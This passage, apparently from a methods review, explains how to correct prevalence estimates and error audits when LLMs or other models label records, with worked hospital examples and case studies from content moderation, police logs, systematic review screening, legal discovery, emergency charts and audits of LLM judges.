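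The hospital also cannot assume that the labels it reviewed resemble the rest. Chang and Zhu (2026), in *Four Ledgers, Not One Score*, audited a system for testing AI on synthetic Japanese care notes. Software had planted 69 errors in the notes. Reviewers had judged 31 of them, not chosen at random, and confirmed 22, or 71%. If all 69 were reviewed, the confirmed share could be anywhere from 31.9% to 87.0%, depending on the other 38. By the same reasoning, a hospital that has read 2,700 negatives and nothing else knows only that its prevalence is between 9% and 82%. It needs a random sample or strong assumptions to narrow that range.

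### Correcting the total with sensitivity and specificity

Rogan and Gladen published the classic correction in 1978, for medical screening tests. It adjusts the total and leaves the individual labels alone. As in the PPV formula,

share labelled yes = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving for prevalence gives

prevalence = (share labelled yes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

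For the hospital, this is (0.31 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.26 / 0.65, which is 40%.

The correction can raise or lower the estimate. *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, shows that it raises the estimate when the share labelled yes is greater than the false positive rate divided by the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. For the hospital's model, that threshold is 0.05 / 0.35, or 14%. At 5% prevalence, the model labels 8.25% of notes yes, which the correction lowers to 5%.

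The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect model and 0 for a model that answers yes equally often for positive and negative records. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that at 0 the labels contain no information about prevalence. When the index is small, any error in the estimated sensitivity or specificity has a large effect on the result. The job site Indeed used an LLM to classify about 4,000 job-matching records and had people check about 100. Sensitivity was 73.5% and specificity 77.8%, giving an index of 0.51. Correcting the LLM's figure to account for these errors raised the share of positives from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval of 47.9% to 85.3%. If the 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given a margin of error of about 9 points, half that of the corrected estimate, so the LLM's labels added no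 precision.

Both error rates have to come from the records in question. If the hospital used a specificity of 97% from elsewhere when its own was 95%, its estimate for the rarer condition would be 7.8% instead of 5%. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a worse case when an LLM judge graded AI answers to biology questions. The judge had an index of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one set of error rates for both models can then reverse the comparison, and in this test it produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

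The formula can also give a negative prevalence, when the share of records the model labels yes is below its false positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such estimates to zero. Its judge, GPT-5.4, had wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs of items from peer reviews, so the estimate became zero whenever the judge matched less than 3.2% of pairs. But with only 94 pairs, the true false positive rate could be from about 1% to 9%, so an estimate of zero is weak evidence that there are no matches.

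The same formula can correct for reviewers' mistakes. In the audit of 300 unread notes, staff who catch 80% of misses and wrongly change 2% of correct labels would report about 14 misses when the true number is 10. The formula gives (14/300 − 0.02) / (0.80 − 0.02), which is 3.4%, or about 10 misses. *From Alarms to Probabilities* (2026) makes this correction for people who listened to recordings of industrial machines. It assumes a false positive rate of 5% to 10% for clear recordings and 15% to 30% for groups with many hard cases. A single rate would have corrected some groups too much and others too little.

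### Measuring the net error in a random sample

Prediction-powered inference skips sensitivity and specificity. People label a random sample of all the records, and the team subtracts the average error in that sample from the model's total. With yes as 1 and no as 0,

prevalence = share labelled yes in all records − average of (label − truth) in the sample

In a random sample of 300 of the hospital's notes, staff would expect 9 false positives and 36 misses. The average error is (9 − 36) / 300, or −0.09, so the estimate is 0.31 + 0.09 = 0.40.

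Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare this method with a tuned version called PPI++:

prevalence = share truly positive in the sample + λ × (share labelled yes in all records − share labelled yes in the sample)

If λ is 0, the model's labels aren't used, and if λ is 1, the result is the same as before. When the collection is much larger than the sample, the best λ is close to PPV + NPV − 1, or 0.73 for the hospital. Staff can get practically the same answer more simply by estimating the PPV and the false omission rate from the sample, then multiplying the PPV by the share of predicted positives and the false omission rate by the share of predicted negatives: 0.31 × 0.903 + 0.69 × 0.174 = 0.40.

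| Method, with 300 random notes read | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels only | 5.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered | 4.3 points |
| PPI++ | 4.0 points |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the older Rogan–Gladen correction unless the model is perfect. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when a team has reliable error rates but can't draw a new random sample.

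They also tried the methods on people's votes between pairs of chatbot answers, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and human votes for a random tenth of each set. The 90% intervals averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++ and 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan–Gladen. Without correction, the interval never contained the true share in three of the six tests. PPI++ was clearly the best of the corrections, but the 41 to 49 human votes in each sample alone would have given intervals roughly 0.24 to 0.26 wide. The judges were so weak (their index was between 0.14 and 0.46) that there was little reason to use them.

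### Weighting each record by its chance of review

These estimates assume that every record is equally likely to enter the sample. If some are more likely than others, the team can divide each reviewed record by its chance of review:

estimated number of positives = sum over reviewed records of (truth / chance of review)

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, combine this with the model's predictions in a method called design-based supervised learning. Each record gets a corrected value:

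corrected value = prediction + (truth − prediction) / chance of review, if a person reviewed it;

corrected value = prediction, if not.

Suppose ten notes are false positives and each has a one-in-ten chance of review. On average staff read one of them, and its value becomes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.1 = −9. The other nine keep the value 1, so the ten add up to zero, as they should. A value of −9 means nothing for a single patient, but averages and regressions on such values are right in large samples, however biased the model is. (The full method replaces the raw label with a prediction from a second model, trained on the human labels.)

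This matters when the hospital wants to explain the diagnosis as well as count it, for example by testing whether anaemia is more common in patients who live alone. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, regressions using labels that were 90% accurate produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

The method requires every record to have a known, nonzero chance of review. Reviewing only the negatives fails this condition because the 3,100 positives are never reviewed, and no weighting can account for the 300 errors among them. A fixed cutoff also fails because notes below it are never reviewed. Otherwise, the chances can be as unequal as the team likes, provided someone records them when drawing the sample.

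### A sample that finds errors and estimates totals

Staff looking for errors should read the notes most likely to be wrong, but estimating a total requires some notes from every group, including groups where most labels are right. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of LLM labels in social science, tests both kinds of sampling. One strategy takes the items with the lowest stated confidence, so the rest have no chance of review. Another trains a small model to predict the LLM's errors and samples in proportion to the predicted risk, but mixes in 10% uniform sampling so that every item has some chance of review.

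The hospital could do something similar with its 2,400 reviews. Staff would read all 1,700 predicted negatives that score 0.3 or more. They would also read random samples of 100 notes from each of the next two bands, 200 from the 3,000 notes below 0.1, and 300 from the predicted positives.

| Use of 2,400 reviews | Missed patients found | False positives removed | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
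| Highest-scoring negatives only | 850 | 0 | 39.5%, with no valid margin |
| Random sample of all notes, with PPI++ | 288 | 72 | 40% ± 1.2 points |
| Mixed design | 721 | 29 | 40% ± 1.7 points |

The mixed design finds 129 fewer patients than reading only the highest-scoring negatives, but it lets the hospital estimate the total soundly and learn the error rates of its positives and its lowest-scoring negatives. The hospital should keep the list and the total separate, because the list would contain 3,792 patients, 5% fewer than the weighted estimate of 4,000.

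### Policy-violating content on Pinterest

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a working system of this kind at Pinterest, the image-sharing platform. It estimates the share of each day's views that went to content breaking a given policy. Violations are rare, so a plain random sample would contain very few. The system gives every item the weight

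weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

and draws items in proportion to their weights. The risk score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero, even if its score is very low. An LLM then labels the sampled items, and the estimate divides each one by its chance of selection. With ν and γ both set to 1, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted by views alone.

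Favoring likely violations too strongly when sampling (a high γ) makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 sampled items, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sample were violations, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few low-risk items with very large weights dominated the result. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores less accurate, the intervals grew by up to 63%, but the estimates showed almost no bias, staying within 0.3% of the truth on average.

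Weighting does not correct the LLM's labeling errors. If 0.1% of views go to violations, and the LLM catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, the measured prevalence is 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Pinterest has people check a random part of the same sample. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence, or when the LLM's bias is large enough to look like a real trend. Pinterest keeps its actual prevalence figures confidential, so the evidence for accuracy comes from the simulations. The higher yield of violations was observed over a year of daily use.

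### Vulnerable people in UK police logs

In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability*, Relins and Birks (2026) had to correct a large overcount. They followed up the study of Boston police narratives with 2,977 incident logs from a British force, which they split into 3,850 segments. They ran a small Llama model five times on each segment for each of four indicators, and used the votes to label the segment "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence" for that indicator. One person then reviewed 250 segments.

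For every indicator, at least 96% of the "no evidence" labels were right. The "uncertain" labels were much less accurate. For homelessness, the reviewer agreed with only 5 of 50, partly because the model had flagged people staying in hotels or hospitals. Checking only the negatives would have found a few missed cases and slightly increased the overcount.

To correct the totals, Relins and Birks drew a new sample of 250 from the reviewed segments, with repeats allowed. They calculated how often review had changed each label to each of the others, relabeled all 3,850 segments at those rates, and repeated the whole process 10,000 times.

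| Indicator | Logs with any evidence, model only | After correction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental ill health | 29.4% | 22.9% | 19.4% to 26.7% |
| Substance misuse | 12.8% | 5.0% | 3.7% to 6.5% |
| Alcohol dependence | 11.9% | 8.2% | 6.3% to 10.3% |
| Homelessness | 9.7% | 2.9% | 2.1% to 4.0% |

The direction of these corrections is convincing, but the intervals are probably too narrow. The reviewer found no mistakes among 171 "no evidence" labels for homelessness, so none of the 10,000 repetitions could contain one. By the rule of three, up to 1.8% of those labels could still be wrong, which is large compared with an estimate of 2.9%. The sample was also not random within each label. Of the 131 "no evidence" segments for mental ill health, 91 were in the sample because the model had detected signs of a different problem. Such segments may well be more likely to mention mental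 illness, in which case the estimate of 22.9% is a little high. Weighting the segments by their chance of review would have corrected this.

Relins and Birks warn against using the labels to make decisions about individuals. The correction estimates how many of the homelessness flags are wrong, but it can't identify which ones.

### What missed positives do to a model trained on the labels

The hospital might also use its labels to train a smaller, cheaper model. If nobody corrects them, 1,200 of the 6,900 examples of "no anaemia" will be notes of patients who have anaemia.

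The damage depends on which positives are missing. If the first model had missed 30% of positives by chance, the new model's scores would be about 30% too low. A note with a true probability of 0.6 would score 0.42 and be classified as negative, but the notes would stay in the same order, so lowering the threshold would fix most of the problem. Real misses follow patterns, though. If the first model misses patients whose notes mention only an iron prescription, the new model learns that such notes are negative, and changing the threshold won't fix that. Reviewing down to a cutoff leaves the lowest-scoring misses uncorrected, and the new model would have learned the most from those.

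The best evidence comes from search. Developers train retrieval models, which find passages that answer a query, on sets of one or more relevant passages and several "hard negatives", passages that look similar but supposedly don't answer the query. In most collections, people marked a few relevant passages and nobody read the rest, so many hard negatives are actually relevant. Training moves the model's representation of the query closer to the passages marked relevant and further from the negatives. *ARHN* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that a false negative, a relevant passage used as a negative, therefore trains the model to move the query away from passages that contain the answer.

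Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, used GPT-4o-mini to look for false negatives in seven such datasets and GPT-4o to recheck the results. The paper reports that up to 56% of the training examples in MS MARCO, the largest dataset, contained at least one false negative, but its counts (326,301 of 485,823) give 67%. The team then trained models on data repaired in different ways and tested them on 16 search datasets, scoring from 0 to 1 how well each model ranked relevant passages in its top ten results.

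| Treatment of the false negatives | E5 (small model) | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them in | 0.508 | 0.504 |
| Remove every example that contains one | 0.506 | Not tested |
| Remove only the false negatives | 0.511 | 0.502 |
| Relabel them as positives | 0.515 | 0.518 |

The gains were small, but relabelling did better than deleting for both models. On the seven datasets least like the training data, relabelling raised E5's score from 0.425 to 0.445.

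This correction is also one-sided. Thakur and colleagues left the existing positives alone because people had chosen them, though they found one that dated the founding of the National Hockey League to 1997 instead of 1917. GPT-4o agreed only modestly with human judges on 670 hard negatives (kappa 0.39), so some of the new positives are probably wrong.

Choi and colleagues show how much the quality of the relabelling matters. They had an open model, Qwen3-32B, promote negative passages that answered the query better than the original positive and drop those that contained a less direct answer. E5's score rose from 0.508 to 0.521. Promoting alone gave 0.511 and dropping alone gave 0.510, so leaving doubtful cases out of training helped. When the smaller Qwen3-8B did the relabelling, the score was 0.501, lower than with no relabelling. It had promoted 31% of the negatives, compared with 16%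 for the larger model.

The hospital should test its new model on a random set of notes that people have labelled from scratch. If it used its own list after a full review of the negatives, the 300 remaining false positives would count as patients with anaemia, and a model that got every note right would appear to have a sensitivity of 93%.

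## How complete review systems have performed

The results in the hospital example depend on invented error rates. Tests on real records show how much reading people can skip in practice and what they lose by skipping it. Most of these tests are retrospective. Researchers run a model on records that people have already labelled, then work out what would have happened if people had read only part of the collection.

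### Literature screening

Relevant papers are usually so rare that people accept the model's exclusions and read only what it includes. Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* by repeating the searches behind 23 medical reviews. The searches returned 119,695 records, of which only 271 belonged in the reviews. Five LLMs screened every record, and the team combined their answers in pairs. Some pairs kept a record if either model included it, and others only if both did. The table shows three of the pairs, with counts calculated from the published rates.

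| Rule for keeping a record | Records left to read | Relevant records missed | PPV | NPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 or Claude Sonnet 3.5 says include | 69,700 | 0 | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 3.5 says include | 6,800 | 17 | 3.7% | 99.98% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.5 both say include | 1,300 | 84 | 14.5% | 99.93% |

All three pairs have an NPV above 99.9%, although the last one lost almost a third of the relevant records.

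Finding the last few relevant records takes a lot of reading. Moving from the third pair to the second means reading 82 more records for each additional relevant one found, and moving from the second to the first means reading about 3,700. According to Sanghera and colleagues, people using current screening tools get through at most about two abstracts a minute. At that rate, reading 3,700 records to find one more relevant one takes about 31 hours.

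The first pair's perfect sensitivity is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the team chose GPT-3.5's prompt after it had found every relevant record in a smaller set of 800. That set contained the same 271 relevant records, so the full run added only irrelevant ones to the test. Still, three people who screened the set of 800 found only 72% to 78% of the relevant records, so a system could miss some and still do better than they did.

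*Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* describes a much smaller model that its developers trained on the labels from a single review, about generative AI in computer science teaching. The model then screened 8,277 other records from the same review and kept 1,154 of them. People would have had 86% fewer records to read but would have missed 3 of the 34 relevant studies (8.8%). With so few relevant studies, the true miss rate could be from 2% to 24%.

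A new team would struggle to get the same saving. The developers had already screened the whole collection by hand, so they could put 138 relevant abstracts, about 80% of the total, into the training and test sets. A team starting from scratch would have to screen about 7,000 of the review's 8,694 records at random to find that many.

Exclusions are less safe when relevant papers are common. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compared people and LLMs at screening records for a review of how people interpret each other's gaze. The lead reviewer first discarded 4,160 records by title alone. Of the remaining 1,131, at least 316 (28%) were relevant. The lead reviewer then screened all 1,131, as did seven LLM runs and a team of four students who divided the records among themselves.

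| Who screened | Records kept | Relevant records found, out of 316 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer | 42% | 262 |
| Students | 45% | 260 |
| GPT-5.4, in batches of about 100 | 44% | 261 |
| GPT-5.4, all records at once | 35% | 211 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, in batches of about 100 | 57% | 265 |
| Lead reviewer or students | 57% | 310 |
| Lead reviewer or GPT-5.4 in batches | 57% | 307 |
| GPT-5.4 in batches, run twice | 48% | 276 |

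When GPT-5.4 screened the records in batches, it missed about as many relevant ones as the human reviewers did. At least 55 of the 638 records it excluded were relevant, about one in twelve, so rereading its exclusions would have been well worth the time. It missed nearly twice as many when given all the records at once, although the runs also differed in their dates and other details.

The results for combined reviewers support using the LLM as a second reader more than as a replacement for the first. Adding the students to the lead reviewer recovered 48 more relevant records for 27 hours of screening, while adding GPT-5.4 recovered 45 for 12 to 24 minutes of human attention. Running GPT-5.4 twice helped much less, because the second run recovered only 15 of the 55 relevant records the first run missed.

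All of these recall figures are probably too high. The lead reviewer checked the full text of a paper only if at least one of four workflows had kept it, so nobody checked the full text of the 209 records that all four had excluded. A later LLM run kept 13 of those, and a second look at the abstracts suggested that two might have been relevant. The lead reviewer also both screened the abstracts and made the final decisions, which may have raised their own score.

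### The dispute over workload savings

Studies of LLM screening often report a "workload saving", but researchers disagree about what it means. *Compact large language models for title and abstract screening in systematic reviews* had three small models rate every record from 0 to 100 and kept the records that at least two models rated 50 or higher. It defined the saving as the share of all records that the models correctly excluded, which ranged from 66% to 91% in three reviews.

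Lai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing workload saving in LLM-assisted screening*, object that this figure describes the models and not the team's work, because a team may want to check some of the exclusions. (They give the range as 79% to 91%, which doesn't match the original paper, but their argument doesn't depend on it.) They propose a different measure:

saving = 1 − (set-up time + time to read the inclusions + time to check the chosen share of exclusions) / time to screen everything by hand

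If set-up takes no time and every record takes equally long to read, the share of work saved is the share of records excluded multiplied by the share of exclusions that nobody checks. When a model excludes 79% of the records, the team saves 79% of the work if it trusts every exclusion, 71% if it checks a tenth of them, and nothing if it checks them all.

The number of exclusions a team should check depends partly on what counts as a miss. The three small models together missed 6% to 10% of the records that people had kept after reading titles and abstracts, but none of the 80 studies that people finally included after reading the full papers. By the rule of three, the true miss rate for included studies could still be nearly 4%, and a team starting a new review can't know which studies it will finally include.

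Lai and colleagues go too far in arguing that a team unwilling to accept any risk must reread every exclusion. They reason that the models' scores were already used to make the decision, so they cannot help locate the misses. But with a cutoff of 50, the team can still read an excluded record rated 45 before one rated 5. Human reviewers don't achieve zero risk either, since both human workflows in the gaze review missed about 17% of the known relevant records. Lai and colleagues are right, though, that a team should decide before running the model what share of exclusions it will check, and should publish that share alongside the saving.

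Neither measure accounts for the harm of missing a study. Madeyski and colleagues examined 29 papers on LLM screening and found five that claimed to save work, none of which accounted for this harm. A simple way to include it is to add up the false positives and the misses, counting each miss as several false positives. Madeyski and colleagues suggest starting with ten false positives per miss and adjusting that number after asking the people who will use the review.

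Worryingly, that ratio favors the pair of models that missed the most records among the three pairs that Sanghera and colleagues tested. The weighted total of misses and false positives is about 69,400 for the pair that missed nothing, 6,700 for the pair that missed 17 records, and 1,900 for the pair that missed 84. The last pair would still have the lowest total at a ratio of 30, the highest that Madeyski and colleagues found in the literature. The pair that missed 17 has the lower total of the two only when a miss counts as more than about 81 false positives.

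A ratio of ten or thirty is hard to judge on its own, though it may sound cautious. Reading 81 abstracts takes about 40 minutes, and most review teams would probably do that to recover a relevant study. The comparison is rough, since people would read some of the false positives in full. A team may find it easier to decide how long it would read to find one more study, and then work out the ratio from that.

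Giving extra weight to missed papers can improve the choice of model. Madeyski and colleagues reanalysed one collection of 9,695 software engineering papers and found that the most accurate LLM missed 63% of the relevant ones. The LLM that scored best on a measure giving relevant papers ten times the weight of irrelevant ones missed 6%.

### Legal review

The best-documented legal comparison is the Redgrave case study mentioned earlier. The law firm searched 45,004 documents from an archive about the opioid industry in two ways. In the first, a lawyer wrote prompts for the LLM-based tool Relativity aiR, and the tool's labels were final. In the second, older software ranked the documents, and a team of 24 people read 34,409 of them and handed over only those they judged responsive. An expert then read a random 1,000 documents without seeing either set of labels and found that 73 were responsive.

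| | Relativity aiR, no human check | Older software, people check its positives |
|---|---|---|
| Recall (95% interval) | 87.7% (77.9% to 94.2%) | 64.4% (52.3% to 75.3%) |
| PPV | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Human time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

*Results Are In*, an article on Relativity's website by Keeling, one of the study's authors, presents this as a 98% cut in hours with better recall. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, a reanalysis by Cormack and Grossman, attributes most of the difference in recall to the human check. The review team had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive. Because that team made the final decision, no software could have achieved recall above about two thirds. If the same team had filtered aiR's positives, aiR's recall would have fallen to 59.5%.

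Without the human check, the older software's recall would have been 97.2%, but only because Redgrave would have handed over 34,409 documents, about three quarters of the collection. Going by the published figures, aiR labelled only about 22% of the documents responsive. It is fairer to compare the two at equal numbers of documents, and Cormack and Grossman found that the differences were then within the margin of error.

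Disagreement about what counts as responsive affects every figure in the study. A document was responsive only if it was relevant to whether companies had followed federal rules on marketing drugs and controlled substances. Reasonable lawyers can apply this test differently, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the review team had accepted. The recall figures therefore partly measure how closely each method matched this expert's reading of the test.

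The time saved also depends on what aiR is compared with. Cormack and Grossman tested a method that learns from a sample of 2,000 documents labelled by the review team, and it matched aiR's results. At the team's pace, labelling that sample would take about 50 to 65 hours. Compared with that, aiR's 18 hours would save about two thirds of the time instead of 98%. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Relativity sells aiR and Cormack and Grossman developed the older method. The study also covers a single collection, in which only 7% of documents were responsive, and aiR's prompts and full price are not public.

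Afterwards, the expert reread 151 documents that he had marked not responsive and aiR had marked responsive, this time seeing aiR's reasons. He changed ten to responsive. Cameron points out in *Gen AI TAR* that, if those changes were right, the expert had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents on his first reading. No second expert judged whether aiR's reasons were correct or just persuasive.

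This recheck could only raise aiR's scores. Counting the ten changes raises its recall to about 89% and its PPV to about 33%. The expert did not recheck the nine or so documents that he had marked responsive and aiR had not, or the documents that both had rejected, where any further misses would be.

### Missed diagnoses in emergency departments

Hospitals look for diagnostic errors by having doctors reread the charts of patients whose care may have gone wrong, such as those who returned soon after going home. Most of these charts contain no error. *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED* (Marks, Gibney and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs could reduce how much doctors have to read. Two doctors reviewed each of 288 charts, settled their disagreements, and found 39 missed opportunities for a correct or timely diagnosis.

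An earlier version of the study, *Scalable screening for emergency department missed opportunities for diagnosis*, reported that reading only the charts the LLM labelled positive cut review time by up to half without missing any errors. The study's own figures show that this method did miss errors. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4's results for the two patient groups that both versions cover.

| Patients | Charts | Missed diagnoses | Charts labelled "no" | Missed diagnoses among the "no" labels |
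|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned and were admitted within 72 hours | 191 | 21 | 98 | 3 |
| Moved to intensive care within 24 hours of admission | 97 | 18 | 59 | 8 |

In the second group, doctors who read only the positives would have overlooked nearly half of the errors. The earlier version also had a third group, of patients who returned within ten days and needed intensive care. The LLM flagged every missed diagnosis in that group, but the reported interval implies that there were only five.

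The published version makes a more modest claim. It uses each model's estimated probability of an error instead of its yes-or-no label, and sets the cutoff so that doctors still find at least 80% of the errors. They could then skip 142 of the 288 charts and finish in 12.2 hours instead of 24, but would miss up to 7 of the 39 errors. They would spend at most 23 minutes reading per error found, compared with 37 minutes if they read every chart.

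Missing up to 18% of the errors may be acceptable when the purpose is to learn from a collection of mistakes, but it would be much harder to defend if the patients still needed the right diagnosis. The estimated saving is also somewhat optimistic, because Marks and colleagues used the same charts to pick the best model and cutoff for each group and to measure the result.

The test results are another reason to keep the probabilities. GPT-5 caught only 6 of the 18 errors in the intensive-care group with its yes-or-no labels, but its probabilities ranked the charts better than any other model's (AUROC 0.82). With a lower threshold, it became the best model for that group.

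### Audits of LLM judges

When an LLM judges the output of another AI system, a positive label usually means the output breaks a rule. Researchers often check only those flagged outputs, but several recent papers have also checked outputs that the judge accepted. In *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on the safety of AI models that take audio input, people labeled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) compared a judge with a human annotator on 855 responses from AI agents with memory of earlier tasks.

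| Audit | "Unsafe" verdicts | Wrong | "Safe" verdicts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 226 | 43 (19%) | 274 | 3 (1.1%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More* | 287 | 112 (39%) | 568 | 2 (0.4%) |

People who checked only the flagged responses would have found 155 of the 160 errors and missed five unsafe responses. For these two judges, that would have been enough for most purposes, but the teams could know this only because they had also checked the "safe" verdicts. The errors changed the totals a lot, since the second judge called 34% of the responses unsafe and the annotator only 21%.

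Other judges miss violations more often than they wrongly flag acceptable responses. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four LLM judges with people on whether AI responses respected human rights, and three of the four erred this way. Fanar was the most lopsided, with 14 misses for every false alarm under one prompt and 20 under another. People who checked only the responses it flagged would have found at most one in fifteen of its errors. Adding examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT produced more false alarms than misses on the same material, so a team that switched from Fanar to ChatGPT would have to change which verdicts it checked.

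One judge's safety filter also blocked it from assessing some responses, and a disproportionate share of those were violations. An audit that leaves out the blocked cases will therefore make such a judge look better than it is.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) shows how checking only accepted cases can make a judge look more accurate than it is. The judge in this study decided whether reported software flaws matched known vulnerabilities. The team checked every match it had accepted and found one mistake. Two security researchers also labeled 50 random findings without seeing the judge's verdicts, and their labels revealed two mistakes, both wrong rejections. Based on this sample, the judge's true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so the full set of findings may contain many more wrong rejections.

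Reviewers can also check equal numbers of each verdict. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) did this with about 200 claims, half of which Gemini 3 Flash had judged supported and half unsupported. Gemini agreed with one annotator on 90% of claims and with the other on 95%. Equal samples give a fair test of both verdicts, but the overall agreement rate must still be weighted by how often the judge gives each one.

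In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) do not weight their human review by how common each verdict is. Their judge, GPT-4.1 nano, checked encyclopedia articles written by an LLM and called each claim supported, refuted or insufficiently documented. A person reviewed 33 claims with each verdict and judged 37 supported, 24 refuted and 38 insufficiently documented. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the judge's errors largely cancel out. But when the judge checked the articles against Wikipedia, it called about 68% of claims supported and only 1% refuted. A wrong "supported" verdict in the sample therefore represents nearly 60 times as many claims as a wrong "refuted" one. Weighting would probably lower the supported share a little, although the unweighted sample suggests that it should rise.

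*How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) labelled only the first 29 of 300 conversation turns that a detector had not flagged. This sample is not random and is too small to be useful.

A judge's apparent false alarms may also be correct. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested whether judges flagged answers that repeated a false claim the researchers had introduced. People reviewed 25 answers that had avoided the false claim but had still been flagged by a judge. In 22 the judge had found a different, genuine error, in two the reference label was wrong, and one was unclear. People also reviewed unflagged answers and found no missed errors, but the sample was small, so up to about 10% of unflagged answers could still contain one.

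### What tests on old records leave out

Retrospective tests, which use records that people have already labelled, are the only practical way to compare many systems on the same data, because no team would screen 119,695 abstracts by hand for each pair of models it wanted to try. When every record has a label, researchers can also count all of a model's misses, which a team using the model for real work cannot do.

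But researchers working from old records can choose a cutoff after seeing the answers. The small-model study calculated the best cutoff for Llama 3.1 in each of its three reviews and got 55, 65 and 97. In the review where 97 was best, a cutoff of 75 would have saved only about 13% of the reading. A new team can't know which of these reviews its own will resemble until people have labelled a sample.

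The models may also have been trained on the answers, because published reviews list the studies they include and LLM developers train on large amounts of published text. Only 9 of the 29 papers that Madeyski and colleagues examined tested a model on a new review. Of the papers that used old reviews, only one reported choosing material published after the model's release.

Marks and colleagues recommend a silent trial before a hospital relies on an LLM. The model would label new charts as they arrive, while doctors still read every chart. This removes the benefit of hindsight and lets researchers see what the model misses, but it doesn't show what doctors do once they can see the labels or are allowed to skip charts. To learn that, researchers have to compare the old and new ways of working, preferably with random assignment.

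Breast screening has had such a trial, although the AI read images and was not an LLM. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two screening methods. In the standard method, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest scores. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the AI.

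To count the cancers that screening had missed, the trial's researchers also recorded those diagnosed before each woman's next appointment. There were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The result is good evidence for dropping the second reading of low-risk cases, but much weaker evidence for leaving them unread, because a radiologist still looked at every mammogram.
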